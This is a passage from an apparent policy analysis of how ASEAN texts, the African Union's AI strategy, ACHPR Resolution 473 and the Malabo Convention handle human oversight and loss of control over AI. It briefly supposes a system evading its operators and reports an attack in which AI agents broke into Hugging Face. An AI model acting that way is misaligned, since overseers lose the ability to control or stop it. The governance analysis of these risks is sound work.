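Leaders agreed to create that network at their 47th summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, in the *Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI SAFE)* (ASEAN, 2025). The declaration's first recital pairs "unlocking" AI's potential with mitigating its risks. CADE's summary, *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, describes the network as voluntary, non-binding and respectful of national sovereignty. It is meant to share knowledge, coordinate research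 and help countries develop safeguards. Leaders acknowledged risks including misinformation, fraud, cross-border harm and uneven technical capacity.

The network supports existing bodies, including the Working Group on AI Governance, which ASEAN set up in March 2024. According to CADE, civil society, universities and companies are also to take part. CADE's account mentions no power to inspect a system, demand documents or order a company to stop. On that account, the network would advise the institutions that oversee AI without overseeing anyone itself.

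The network's membership is slightly unclear. Digital Policy Alert's *Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network* lists ten states and omits Timor-Leste, which joined ASEAN at the same summit. Leaders left the operating framework and a "sustainable funding model" to ministers, with Malaysia to draft the proposal.

Although CADE's headline announces a launch, leaders had adopted only the decision to set the network up. Progress after that was slower than officials had expected:

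- In August 2025 The Sun's *ASEAN AI Safety Network to debut at October 2025 summit* reported an initial rollout by early 2026.
- In January 2026 Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced that ASEAN's digital ministers had endorsed the declaration and that the secretariat would sit in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026).
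- In May slides published by Development Asia (2026) still put the network's establishment in the future, though within the year.
- On 18 July Kao (2026), in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, promised that ASEAN would formally establish it "within this year".

A news search on 4 December 2026 found no report that the network had launched. More than a year after the leaders' decision, its public record consisted of a declaration, a host city and a timetable. The delay does not prove that the project has failed, since eleven governments must agree on money and staff.

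### Human judgement in the statements of 2026

The Philippines chaired ASEAN in 2026 and focused its AI agenda on small businesses. After the May summit in Cebu, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. said AI could improve energy forecasts, food monitoring and social protection, provided the tools "remain anchored in human judgment, accountability and in global standards", as SunStar's *Asean eyes AI boost for MSMEs* (2026) reported. The chair's statement from the summit, quoted by THEPHILBIZNEWS, describes AI as "a transformative tool" for small firms and health services.

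Kao went further in Shanghai that July. He said that despite differing national interests, there was still a "shared consensus" that AI "must not surpass or replace humans". Of the regional statements on AI that year, this comes closest to a concern about AI systems themselves. It was one sentence in a speech, with no procedure attached. It would also be hard to apply literally, because software already outperforms people at many narrow tasks and companies buy it for that reason.

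Leaders adopted a more formal text, the *ASEAN Leaders' Declaration on AI-Powered MSME Growth*, in Manila on 15 November (MSME stands for micro, small and medium enterprises). According to Asianet Newsable's *ASEAN Leaders Back New AI Declaration to Boost MSME Digital Growth*, it encourages members to strengthen voluntary frameworks and adopt international standards in areas including transparency, accountability and human oversight. Training should teach entrepreneurs to use AI critically and to remain accountable for decisions that AI supports. The furniture exporter would therefore remain responsible for the deal her agent made. The article does not describe any help with supervising the agent, such as a requirement that the tool's suppliers give her a way to halt it.

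Two agreements with outside partners followed on 17 November. India and ASEAN committed to responsible and ethical use of AI in disaster management, including early warning, as IANS reported in *India, ASEAN commit to ethical use of AI in disaster management* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, announced a partnership with ASEAN to address threats from AI, according to the news aggregator Head Topics in *ASEAN adopts online scam principles, DEFA signed*. Leaders adopted or noted 117 documents across the Manila meetings, according to Kao in VietnamPlus' *49th ASEAN Summit highlights action-oriented regional cooperation*. One of these documents may well include a passage on AI agents, so the small-business declaration may not be ASEAN's final position on autonomy.

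ASEAN has also looked beyond individual AI decisions in defence, which the 2024 Guide leaves out. An ASEAN text of 26 February 2025, which "The World and Japan" Database (2025) reproduces, lists "overdependence" among the dangers of AI in the defence sector, along with miscalculation, an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict. Overdependence is close to what safety researchers call passive loss of control. An army that can no longer plan without its software will not regain that ability by switching the software off.

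### Wider concern without new powers

These texts widen ASEAN's attention from the person who approves a decision to the system behind it. Tests before release, shared incident reports and alignment research all address faults that no single reviewer could see. The change is mainly in subject matter. Since 2025 ASEAN has added topics and an organisation to discuss them, but companies still hold the power to override or stop a system and choose their own level of supervision, as under the 2024 Guide.

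The agenda may also be partly borrowed. The Expanded Guide's sources include Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), and Singapore had already supplied the risk matrix and the loops, so the nine areas plausibly came from Singapore too. Borrowing is not a fault in itself, and shared headings make it easier for companies to work across borders. Industry's role deserves more suspicion. ASEAN consulted Accenture's specialists on the text, used the firm as a case study and cited its estimate that generative AI is a nearly S$6 trillion economic opportunity for the wider Asia-Pacific region through 2038.

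The lack of any duty reflects members' choice as much as the limits on ASEAN's powers, since they were willing to bind themselves on digital trade while keeping their commitments on human oversight voluntary. On 14 November 2026 ASEAN ministers signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which Kao describes as legally binding and which ASEAN expects to enter into force in early 2027, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026). Its AI provisions concern cooperation. Allan Gepty, a Philippine trade official, told reporters before the signing that AI agreements among members typically mean economic and technical cooperation, such as retraining workers, and that members would negotiate specific programmes once the agreement took effect, according to SunStar's *Asean regional AI policy eyed amid digital economy pact signing* (2026).

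Uneven capacity among ASEAN members is the strongest argument for the network and the most likely reason for it to disappoint. Singapore has had an AI Safety Institute since 2024. According to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*, its tests include whether a model's safeguards hold up in languages other than English. Malaysia announced its own institute in 2026, according to *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO*. A country without testers could gain a great deal from these institutes' results, particularly for a model that behaves safely in English and badly in Khmer or Lao. But the network can offer little more than forums until ministers settle its funding, and forums alone will not give that country's regulator the staff to act on a warning.

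Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027. In September 2026 it joined more than 20 countries in calling for binding international control of the most advanced models, a stronger position than any in ASEAN's texts. Its announced plans for the chairmanship focus on shared AI tools and easier use of data across borders for the region's smaller firms (Baharudin 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*).

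## The African Union's Continental AI Strategy of 2024: oversight by institutions

The African Union wrote its strategy for governments, whereas ASEAN left the choice of supervision to companies. The strategy relies on independent national bodies, public registers of AI systems, impact assessments, and a regional board that would review some systems before they are built. Its roughly sixty pages contain no rule for human review of an AI system's decisions.

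### Eight principles

The African Union sets out eight guiding principles:

- Local First: AI should above all address African challenges, such as healthcare, food security and clean energy, with African solutions and local talent.
- People-centred: AI should promote inclusive growth, well-being and "cultural renaissance", including in rural and remote areas.
- Human Rights and Human Dignity: AI must respect the rights in the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, the continent's main human rights treaty, and in international law.
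- Peace and Prosperity: AI should advance peaceful societies and protect the natural environment.
- Inclusion and Diversity: AI should benefit everyone, discriminate against no one and empower women.
- Ethics and Transparency: states should adopt responsible AI and avoid bias, wider inequality and loss of culture.
- Cooperation and Integration: states should govern AI together and become able to "self-manage their data and AI".
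- Skills Development, Public Awareness and Education: people should learn what they need for a future with AI.

None of the eight concerns human oversight. The second sounds closest, but it is about people benefiting from AI and gives them no power over a system. The seventh concerns control by countries. The strategy's definition of AI describes machines that can "operate autonomously" and make decisions to achieve objectives that humans have identified, but it also does not specify who, if anyone, checks those decisions.

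The Continental AI Strategy's background chapter summarises Resolution 473, in which the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called on states to maintain human control over AI. The phrase "human control" appears nowhere else in the strategy. The same chapter also summarises UNESCO's *Recommendation*, but the African Union lists "human autonomy" among its principles where UNESCO has "human oversight and determination". The two principles overlap, but a claimant can be free to make her own choices even when nobody has the power to correct the software that decides her case.

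### What the sector chapters ask of the person in charge

The chapter on public services does not require a welfare officer to read the file before a payment stops, or to be able to reject the AI's recommendation. Among the chapters on particular sectors, a rule on human checks would fit best here, because the African Union lists "safety net payments to citizens" first among the services that AI could improve, ahead of tax collection and policing. It expects AI to detect anomalies, improve decisions and free officers for "more critical tasks", which could mean taking welfare officers off individual cases. It also wants civil servants to learn how to implement and manage AI, which would help welfare officers understand their software.

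The African Union names "reliance on algorithms for patient care" as an ethical issue in health, which is the closest it comes to discussing automation bias. It proposes raising awareness and sharing experience among countries. Elsewhere it suggests that governments may need rules for approving AI as a medical device. Such approval would test the product, but it would not settle whether the doctor or the software makes the diagnosis.

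The education chapter is more protective. It states that AI must not threaten teachers' rights or undermine pupils' thinking, and that governments should have "pre-emptive validation mechanisms" to check systems before schools use them. It also endorses software that marks assignments, but does not recommend that teachers review the marks or that pupils be able to contest them.

The private-sector chapter treats faster decisions and the automation of routine work as benefits. It recommends surveys, forums and research into promising industries, but gives companies no guidance on supervising what they automate. The data chapter covers quality, sharing, storage and the protection of personal data, but not decisions that software makes using the data.

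National law may fill part of this gap. The African Union advises governments to begin by enacting and fully implementing the laws they already have or plan, including those on data protection, consumer protection and whistle-blowing, and then to see whether amendments could cover harms from AI. Akana and King'ori, in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, likewise expect data protection and governance laws to play a key role in regulating AI. The Malabo Convention, the African Union's treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, is part of the same legal framework. A claimant may therefore have a right to human review in some African countries but not in others, depending on national statutes.

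The strategy's general actions include ensuring that AI systems are explainable and reinforcing accountability in how developers design them. These two actions are relevant to human oversight but do not provide it. An explanation would help an officer using an AI system only if she could also overrule it. The OECD summary of the strategy describes a "strong emphasis on governance, ethics, and oversight", which is accurate if "oversight" means institutional oversight.

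### Regulators, registers and impact assessments

The main proposal is for the African Union to help its member states set up independent institutions to oversee the use of AI, enforce standards "as they emerge", and provide redress for violations. Independence is important for welfare payments because the government itself would be deploying the AI, and a ministry is poorly placed to judge its own software.

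The strategy does not specify whether these institutions could inspect an AI system, demand logs, impose fines or order a ministry to switch a system off. They would have little to enforce at first, because standards would come later and the strategy proposes none on human review. Some countries may also lack an agency to enforce AI rules, since a map in the African Union's draft of May 2024 has a separate category for countries that have a data protection law but no agency to enforce it.

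The second proposal is for public registers listing the AI systems in use in each member state, the groups and individuals they may affect, any incidents, and how to complain or make inquiries. Claimants often cannot challenge software because they do not know it exists, and a register would let them find out. It would also make incidents public, whereas ASEAN's plans for incident reporting include no public list. But "AI systems being used in Member States" could, read literally, include even the spelling checkers on phones. A workable register would need a narrower scope, probably starting with public bodies and high-risk uses. It would also be more useful if each entry named the person who can stop the system, a detail the African Union does not list.

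The third proposal is impact assessments, in which assessors would identify a system's harmful effects, measure them and find ways to reduce them, both before rollout and afterwards. The African Union recommends UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment*, a method for project teams, and suggests consulting the communities affected. Such an assessment could catch the fault in the welfare software before any payment stops. If many people in a district share a surname and the tax records lack a reliable identity number, the assessors can predict false matches.

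If a country adopted all three proposals, the assessment might remove the worst errors, the claimant could learn from the register where to complain, and the independent institution could order the ministry to repay her. These steps would help more people than one attentive officer could, but they would come too early or too late to prevent an individual mistake. The strategy has no rule about the officer, who is the only person able to prevent the mistake on the day the software recommends stopping her payment.

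This approach has a reasonable defence. The African Union was writing for 55 governments with very different levels of capacity, and a continental strategy is not the place to prescribe how individual offices work. Because of automation bias, a rule requiring a human reviewer may also achieve little on its own. But a single principle stating that people must be able to correct and stop AI systems would have been easy to include and would have given national legislators something to build on. UNESCO, whose staff helped with the strategy, had already supplied most of the wording for such a principle.

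### A review before anyone builds the system

The most unusual proposal is for a "regional independent AI Ethics Board" to review applications from AI research groups that want to develop novel, large-scale systems that could significantly affect African societies. ASEAN's texts contain nothing similar, since they give no outside body the power to refuse a developer permission to begin.

The African Union's strategy describes the board in one sentence and sets out no procedure for it. The closest model is probably the research ethics committee, whose approval a medical team needs before it recruits patients. Under a similar system, a group in Nairobi that wanted to train a health-advice model for East Africa would apply to the board before training began, describing the project's purpose, data and scale, the people it would affect and the tests it planned. The board could approve the project,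 attach conditions or refuse. It could also ask who would be able to shut the system down, and require an answer before the group had spent its money and had a reason to defend the product.

Reviewing a project before the system is built helps prevent loss of control, because a refused system is never built. A single review would not be enough, because developers often discover what a large model can do only after they have trained it. The board would need to review the project again before release, a step the strategy does not mention.

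The larger problem is that few developers might have to apply. The African Union describes the lack of computers powerful enough to train large-scale models as one of the continent's main barriers. According to Capital FM's *Africa is racing to write AI rules, but who are they for?*, Africa has an estimated 0.6% of the world's data centre capacity, against nearly 45% in the United States. The systems most likely to affect African societies are therefore being trained elsewhere, by companies with no obligation to ask a board in Africa for permission. Local groups that adapt a foreign model might not need permission either, because adapting one is neither novel nor large-scale.

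In its present form, the board could thus burden the few African groups that attempt ambitious projects but not their foreign competitors, which is hard to square with Local First. Member states could reduce the problem by extending the review to large systems that anyone wants to sell or use in Africa, and by making approval a condition of public contracts or of access to the shared African datasets that the strategy proposes. Restricting access to the datasets may have little effect, since the African Union concedes that a handful of companies already hold most data on the African population. Attaching the condition to public contracts would have more effect, because governments are major customers and the strategy already calls for standards on their purchases of AI.

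### Safety as security, and control as sovereignty

The African Union groups the main risks of AI under four headings, none of which covers loss of control. Environmental risks include carbon emissions and the water that data centres use. System-level risks are bias and loss of privacy. Structural risks are lost jobs, gender inequality, an "AI divide" and threats to intellectual property. "Risks to African values" are disinformation, election manipulation, unlawful surveillance and the misuse of indigenous knowledge.

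The safety chapter opens by defining a safe and secure system narrowly, as one that unauthorised or malicious people cannot enter, that suffers no data breaches, and whose operators quickly find and isolate any breach that occurs. The welfare software would count as safe under this definition if nobody had hacked it, even while it wrongly stopped payments to hundreds of people. A system that evaded its own operators would also count as safe, because there would be no intruder.

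The rest of the chapter goes beyond its definition. It draws on a British government paper to list threats to digital life, political systems and physical safety, the last of which arises as generative AI enters critical infrastructure and military systems. It also describes one way military AI could go wrong. One state's software wrongly predicts a conflict, and the state raises its alert level. A rival's software classifies this as a threat and recommends that the rival do the same, so each side reinforces the other's error. Breaking this loop requires someone who can question the prediction and has the authority to act on that doubt. The African Union calls for more research, an expert group on peace and security, and a larger African role in international talks, but it does not ask that a commander confirm the software's recommendations.

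The Continental AI Strategy lists external influence from AI technologies developed outside Africa as a separate risk that "may undermine national sovereignty", along with Pan-African values and civil liberties. The concern is reasonable for a continent that imports most of its AI. The strategy recommends that AI development depend mainly on funding from African governments and companies "to ensure sovereign AI capabilities". However, local ownership would not by itself give anyone the power to override an AI system.

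In its chapter on global governance, the strategy recommends that the African Union Commission, the organisation's secretariat, coordinate and lead Africa's part in debates on the "future planetary and existential risks of AI". Existential risks are usually understood as those that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, but the strategy does not define the term or use it anywhere else. The actions that follow are diplomatic: common positions before major events, training for delegates, and bids to host meetings. The recommendation does not specify what position Africa should take on these risks.

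The strategy also calls for African-led research on the short-, medium- and long-term risks of AI, supported by funding, fellowships and research chairs. The subjects include people, economies, the labour market, value systems "and their futures". This research could cover loss of control, although the African Union does not suggest it. The strategy asks member states to develop flexible rules for the safety and security challenges of "advanced and complex AI Systems".

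These passages show that the African Union did not dismiss extreme risks. Diplomacy is a sensible way to address them for governments that host few of the relevant developers. But delegates who lead a debate on existential risk need advisers who understand how a system might escape control, and a safety chapter focused on hackers and data breaches will not prepare them for that debate.

### From the May draft to the final text

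The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) dates from May, a month after online consultations and two months before adoption. Its proposals for independent national institutions, registers and the ethics board carried over into the final text almost word for word, but several smaller references to human agency and accountability did not.

| Subject | Draft, May 2024 | Final text, July 2024 |
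|---|---|---|
| Checks on AI for schools | Criteria include human accountability for data protection, explainability and the effect on human agency | Checks remain, without criteria |
| AI in public services | "Enforce mechanisms for transparency and accountability in AI decision-making processes" | Absent from the chapter |
| AI and online information | Concerns about "control" and "human agency" in choosing what to see | Both terms gone; concern about independent decisions remains |
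| AI-based surveillance | Effective regulation, especially to protect rights defenders | Recommendation gone; illegal surveillance remains on the list of threats |
| What foreign AI may undermine | "Democratic sovereignty" | "National sovereignty" |
| Source of expertise | A regional observatory to train policymakers and oversight bodies | An advisory board to train policymakers |
| Who leads on existential risks | An "African Alliance on AI", a political bloc | The African Union Commission |
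| Explainability | Mentioned as a criterion for school systems | An action for AI systems in general |

The change from "democratic" to "national" sovereignty shifts the focus from the power of citizens, who may need protection from their own government's software, to the power of the state. This edit and the removal of the recommendation on surveillance suggest that some governments were uncomfortable with text that limited them, but this is an inference, since neither version explains the changes.

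Some of the cuts may have been made to save space. The education chapter was very long in May, and the African Union shortened it drastically, which may be why references to human agency there were removed. Other changes strengthened oversight. Explainability became a general aim, and the final text opens with a "Call for Action" that gives more prominence to the expert group, the safety conference and research on long-term risks. The heading "Ethics" became "Ethics and Transparency", but the paragraph under it did not change and does not mention transparency.

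Two omissions from the final text could matter in practice. The draft's observatory was to strengthen "oversight bodies" as well as policymakers. The strategy relies on these bodies, but the advisory board's stated task no longer mentions them. The draft also had an annex that distinguished narrow AI from "strong" AI, able to perform the full range of human mental tasks, and noted that no such system yet existed. Without the annex, the final text refers to existential risk but doesn't explain what kind of system might cause it.

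### Implementation to late 2026

The African Union planned two phases between 2025 and 2030. The first, in 2025 and 2026, covers governance frameworks, national strategies, training and fundraising, and should include the creation of the advisory board. A review follows in 2027, and the core projects begin in 2028. The strategy sets no separate date for the ethics board and gives no budget. The draft had put the cost at "ZZZ million", a placeholder, and the final text omits the sentence.

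Public activity since adoption has consisted mostly of meetings and diplomacy:

- In 2025 a high-level dialogue at a technology fair in Ethiopia drew participants from over 40 African countries, including heads of state, according to PIDA's *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa’s Prosperity and Collaboration*. PIDA is the African Union's infrastructure programme.
- On 16 April 2026 the Peace and Security Council, the African Union body that deals with conflicts, adopted a communiqué on AI, governance, peace and security at a ministerial meeting, as Digital Policy Alert's *African Union adopted Communique on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.
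- In July the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, launched a 40-member commission on AI. Munga (2026), in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?*, notes that Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, co-chairs it and that the African Union's commissioner for infrastructure and energy is a member.
- On 7 September the African Union Commission gathered African ambassadors in Geneva to coordinate their position in negotiations on AI and signed an agreement with the ITU, according to iAfrica's *Africa’s AI Push Needs Authority Limits for Autonomous Agents*.

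The Geneva meeting comes closest to what the strategy prescribes, because it asked the Commission to build common positions. The communiqué shows progress on the peace and security agenda. Two searches found no sign of the new ethics board, advisory board, expert group or annual safety conference, but that is too little evidence to conclude that they don't exist, since a committee can start work without publicity. If the advisory board has not been set up by the end of 2026, the African Union will have missed its own deadline.

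AUDA-NEPAD, the African Union's development agency, has its own AI roadmap for Africa covering the same years as the Continental AI Strategy, 2025 to 2030. The two plans could reinforce each other or leave a small ministry unsure which to follow and which office to ask for help.

National strategies have advanced more visibly. The African Union counted six countries with stand-alone AI strategies in 2024. *AI regulation in Africa* (Yilma and Mutung'u, 2026) reports that over a dozen African states had adopted AI policies of some kind by June 2026, though the two counts may use different definitions. Policies are also easier to produce than the independent institutions that would oversee AI under them.

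### Critics and replies

Yilma and Mutung'u, who work on law and technology at the University of Leeds and Strathmore University in Nairobi, argue that copying the European model of AI regulation will not work in Africa. This criticism partly applies to the strategy, which lists the EU AI Act first among the foreign rules the African Union would consider. But the strategy also calls for "flexible and adaptable" model laws that states can fit to their own needs, and it starts from the laws they already have. On human oversight, the problem is closer to copying too little, because the African Union borrowed Europe's general emphasis on risk but left out the detailed duties in Article 14 of the Act.

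A second criticism concerns public participation. Capital FM reported in October 2026 that governments' frameworks focus largely on growth, investment and competitiveness, and that it remains unclear whether ordinary citizens have a say. The African Union held consultations before the draft. It also wants open public consultation on national strategies and a hearing for affected communities in impact assessments, but governments can choose whether to follow that advice. Campaigners responded by forming a six-member council, APiAC, whose members come from fields including journalism, open technology and language AI. One member, Kofi Yeboah, said that "a gap in who decides is harder to close" than the gap in infrastructure. The council will commission research and advise governments for an initial two years but will not act as a regulator.

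Munga has doubts about the diplomatic route. The ITU's new commission follows an earlier one on broadband, which issued more than seventy recommendations over fifteen years but has not met its target of getting everyone online. Only 36% of people in Africa use the internet. She still sees an opportunity, because Africa has the largest group of policymakers on the new commission and could use it to pursue shared priorities.

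An opinion piece in iAfrica, written by a man who helps organisations adopt AI, makes the most specific proposal on human control. He cites an industry report in which 88% of African organisations were embedding AI agents in their operations. He also cites the attack earlier in 2026 in which agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An African ethics board could not have reviewed that model, because OpenAI was testing it internally in another jurisdiction. Such a board could do more about the agents that African organisations deploy.

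For each of these agents, he wants an "authority map" that records what it can read, change and spend, whom it can contact, and how long it may run without human review. An agent that can alter a benefit record should have approval thresholds and automatic shutdown conditions, while one that only summarises regulations needs much less. He thinks this fits the direction the African Union is already taking. His calls for independent evaluation and incident reports do fit, since they resemble the strategy's ethics board and registers. But limits on how long a system may act unsupervised and conditions for shutting it down would be new to the strategy. The next scheduled chance to add them is the 2027 review.

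## The African Commission's call for human control and the Malabo Convention

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights (ACHPR), the African Union's human rights body, called for human control of AI three years before the strategy appeared. The ACHPR has 11 members and sits in Banjul, in The Gambia. It promotes human rights, interprets the African Charter and handles complaints of violations, according to Biometric Update's *Comments wanted on study detailing rights impact of AI adoption in Africa*. It is separate from the African Union Commission.

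### Meaningful human control

The ACHPR made the call in paragraph 6 of its *Resolution on the need to undertake a Study* (2021), better known as Resolution 473. It "appeals" to states to ensure that AI and other new technologies with "far reaching consequences for humans" remain "under meaningful human control", and adds that this emerging norm "should be codified as a human rights principle".

The phrase comes from the debate on weapons. In General Comment No. 3, its 2015 interpretation of the Charter's right to life, the ACHPR wrote that people should keep meaningful control over any machine that selects human targets or uses force. Resolution 473 cites that comment and a 2018 statement in which African governments told UN experts on autonomous weapons that giving up control to machines was "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant".

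In 2021 the ACHPR extended the idea of meaningful human control from weapons to any AI with far-reaching consequences, where it is harder to apply. A commander who approves a strike makes one identifiable decision, and an investigator can ask what she knew and whether she could have refused. A welfare agency's software may make thousands of small recommendations a day. Control over it depends partly on the officer who opens each file, but also on the people who set the thresholds, read the error reports and can switch the software off. The ACHPR does not define "meaningful", so a ministry could claim that a signature on each case is enough, but the claim would be weak because the word would then add nothing.

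The clause would probably cover stopped welfare payments, since the preamble lists social security among the rights that AI affects. ASEAN's human-out-of-the-loop category, which has no override, would be hard to reconcile with paragraph 6 for any system of that kind.

Paragraph 6 also applies to the technologies themselves, not just to their decisions. A ministry that checked every payment but could neither alter nor switch off the software would not comply. Neither would a ministry whose system evaded its operators, so this paragraph is the closest any of the African texts comes to a rule against loss of control. The ACHPR was probably not thinking mainly of that risk, since its stated aim is to avert threats to fundamental rights and most of the preamble concerns matters such as disinformation, hate speech, privacy, policing and the right to work.

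In the same resolution, the ACHPR urges states to ensure that people affected by AI decisions can easily understand those decisions. It also asks the African Union for a regional regulatory framework, which the non-binding 2024 strategy did not provide.

### What the ACHPR can do about it

The African Charter is a treaty and binds the states that have joined it, whereas Resolution 473 is soft law. The resolution's word "appeals" imposes no duty, and the wish to see the norm codified implies that it was not yet settled law. The resolution could still carry weight if the ACHPR relied on it when deciding what a Charter right requires.

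Commissioners already use their earlier interpretations in dealings with governments. In March 2026, after an activist from a South African shack dwellers' movement was killed, they wrote to the government asking it to investigate and to carry out the recommendations in General Comment No. 3. *Working Group on Extractive Industries, Environment and Human Rights Violations*, Dersso's (2026) report as a commissioner, describes the letter. General Comment No. 3 also covers machines that select human targets, so a commissioner could write in similar terms to a state that bought an autonomous weapon.

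A welfare claimant could try the complaints procedure, but she would have to show that the state had breached the Charter, and the ACHPR would not retry her case. Business Day's *AU rights body dismisses Mkhwebane’s challenge to impeachment process* (2026) reports that the ACHPR told South Africa's former public protector, Busisiwe Mkhwebane, that it had no power to hear appeals from national courts. The procedure is also slow. The ACHPR adopted the Mkhwebane decision at a session that ended in March 2025 and sent it to the parties in July 2026.

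A complaint about a private lender would be harder still, because the ACHPR judges states, not companies. The borrower could argue that her government had failed to protect her. Dersso made a comparable argument about xenophobic violence in South Africa when he reminded the government that it must protect people's rights from attacks by private groups as well as respect those rights itself. It is unclear whether the ACHPR would apply this reasoning to a lender's software.

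States also have to report regularly on how they apply the Charter, and these reports would be a natural place for the ACHPR to ask about human control of AI. But according to the ACHPR's *Final Communiqué of the 87th Ordinary Session* (2026), 36 of 54 countries have at least one overdue report and another six have never submitted one. Only seven are up to date, and the remaining five are in the review cycle.

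### A study still in revision

In Resolution 473, the ACHPR also committed to a study that would develop guidelines and norms on AI and human rights. The study could define what a person must be able to do for her control to count as meaningful, which paragraph 6 does not. Work began with a workshop in 2023. Experts reviewed a first draft in Nairobi in May 2024, and a wider consultation followed in Kigali that autumn, with technical support from the University of Pretoria's Centre for Human Rights (ACHPR, 2024).

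The public draft of the ACHPR's *Study on human and peoples’ rights and artificial intelligence*, dated 8 April 2025, runs to about 145 pages before its annexes. It goes through the Charter right by right, so weapons and automated decisions would fall mainly under the chapters on life, liberty, fair trial, and peace and security. A final part covers governance and recommendations.

Like the strategy, the study begins with what Africa could gain from AI, including better policymaking, fairer elections, higher farm yields and medical diagnosis in remote areas. Its problem statement then turns to mass surveillance, discrimination by police and courts, and job losses, followed by Africa's uneven readiness, its reliance on technology designed elsewhere, and foreign companies' extraction of its data, which the ACHPR calls "data colonialism". The ACHPR warns that countries that depend too heavily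 on imported AI become vulnerable to external influence, and recommends building local expertise. This expertise would also help with human control, because regulators need engineers to examine a system before ordering changes to it.

Human control featured more prominently when the ACHPR asked for comments. In its call, which Amnesty International's *DRAFT Study on human and peoples' rights and artificial intelligence* quotes, the ACHPR warned of serious risks to privacy, equality and other rights "particularly in the absence of meaningful human control". Outside groups had other priorities. ICNL, a non-profit that works on civil society law, filed a joint submission with African digital rights groups, asking for more on privacy and for a role for civil society in drafting AI strategies and implementing oversight. *African Commission study on AI and emerging technologies in Africa* (2025),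 a summary by the southern African media freedom group MISA, stressed data privacy, ethical use and AI's importance for economic growth.

In his report to the May 2026 session, Dersso, who leads the study, wrote that he was completing the final revision so that the ACHPR could consider and adopt it in July. The ACHPR's *Final communiqué of the 88th ordinary session* (2026) does not list the study among the documents that commissioners adopted or reviewed that month, though they did review draft guidelines on technology companies' responsibilities for the integrity of information. As of the end of July 2026, the ACHPR had not adopted the study it ordered more than five years earlier. The private part of the next session was due to start on 21 September. Before the public part in Dakar in October, the campaign group Paradigm Initiative complained that AI policy in Africa was developing slowly,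 as MyJoyOnline's *Paradigm Initiative steps up calls over digital rights, internet freedom in Africa* reported.

Because of the delay, governments that are now writing AI policies and want to follow paragraph 6 have one sentence to work from. In April 2025, the month the ACHPR released its draft, African governments adopted the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence in Kigali. The declaration, like the resolution, is soft law. Munga treats it and the strategy as a starting point for practical ways of deploying AI on the continent.

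### The Malabo Convention and a refused loan

African law contains a binding rule on automated decisions, in a treaty that predates the current wave of AI. The African Union adopted its convention on cybersecurity and personal data protection in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, in 2014. It entered into force in June 2023, after Mauritania became the fifteenth state to ratify it. The others were Angola, Cabo Verde, Congo, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Guinea, Mauritius, Mozambique, Namibia, Niger, Rwanda, Senegal, Togo and Zambia. Large economies such as Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa were not among the fifteen, although countries outside the treaty may have similar rules in their own laws.

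Under the Convention, nobody should be subject to a decision that meets all three of these conditions:

- it produces legal effects for the person or "significantly affects him/her to a substantial degree";
- it is "based solely on automated processing of data";
- the purpose of the processing is to evaluate "certain personal aspects" of that person.

For example, a market trader in Lusaka might apply for a loan on her phone to buy stock for the busy season. The lender's software analyses her mobile payment history, predicts that she will not repay and rejects her application. She had no right to a loan, so the refusal may not change her legal position, but losing a season's trade should count as a substantial effect. No employee took part, and the software was evaluating her reliability as a borrower. All three conditions appear to be met, so the lender should not have relied on the software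 alone.

The rule does not specify what a human decision-maker must do, and it gives the trader no explicit right to an explanation or a fresh decision. Other parts of the Convention may help her. According to DataGuidance, a legal research service, people also have rights to information, to access their data, to object and to have errors corrected, and each state must set up a data protection authority. If the software had confused her records with those of another trader of the same name, she could have the error corrected and apply again. Her success would depend on how Zambia applies the treaty and on whether she learned that a machine had refused her.

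The rule may also be too broad if read literally. The paragraph has no exception for customers who agree to an automated decision, and an instant approval produces legal effects just as a refusal can. A data protection authority that enforced the paragraph as written would have to stop instant lending, even for borrowers who are happy with it. Authorities are more likely to concentrate on refusals and other harmful decisions, but the paragraph gives them no guidance on that choice.

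### What the rule leaves out

The word "solely" is the easiest way around the rule. Suppose the lender hires a clerk to confirm every refusal, 960 in an eight-hour day, which leaves her 30 seconds for each. She cannot see the payment history, and her manager expects her to agree. Formally, a person now makes the decision. A strict authority could disregard her signature as a formality, but nothing in the paragraph requires it to. Even if the lender gave her more time, automation bias would weaken the check.

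The ACHPR's word "meaningful" addresses this problem. A national law could combine the two texts by treating a decision as automated unless someone with the information, time and authority to change it has examined the case. A lender's decision with only a token signature would then still count as automated.

Another limit is that the rule protects only individuals whom software evaluates, and many of the systems that could do the most damage do not evaluate anyone. The table applies both African texts to several cases of this kind and to some that are closer to the loan.

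| System | Malabo Convention (binding on the states that ratified it) | Resolution 473 (soft law) |
|---|---|---|
| Lending software rejects half of all applicants, and staff read the rest | Covers the applicants rejected unseen | Calls for control if the consequences are far-reaching |
| Welfare software stops a payment because two records do not match | Probably covered, but a ministry could argue that matching records is not evaluating a person | Calls for control; the preamble mentions social security |
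| Software balances a power grid without personal data | Not covered | Calls for control, since a blackout can be far-reaching |
| A weapon selects targets by heat or movement | Probably not covered | Calls for control; the norm began with weapons |
| A company's AI agent bargains with suppliers and pays them | Usually not covered | Depends on the amounts and the harm at stake |

Only the resolution covers the grid and the weapon, where a failure could kill people, and it cannot be enforced. The Convention gives the trader a legal rule, but that rule applies to the decision about her and includes no power to halt the lender's software for everyone else. It does nothing about active loss of control, which can happen whether or not a system evaluates people. It could help slightly with passive loss of control, because a lender that obeyed the rule would have to keep staff who can assess borrowers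 themselves.

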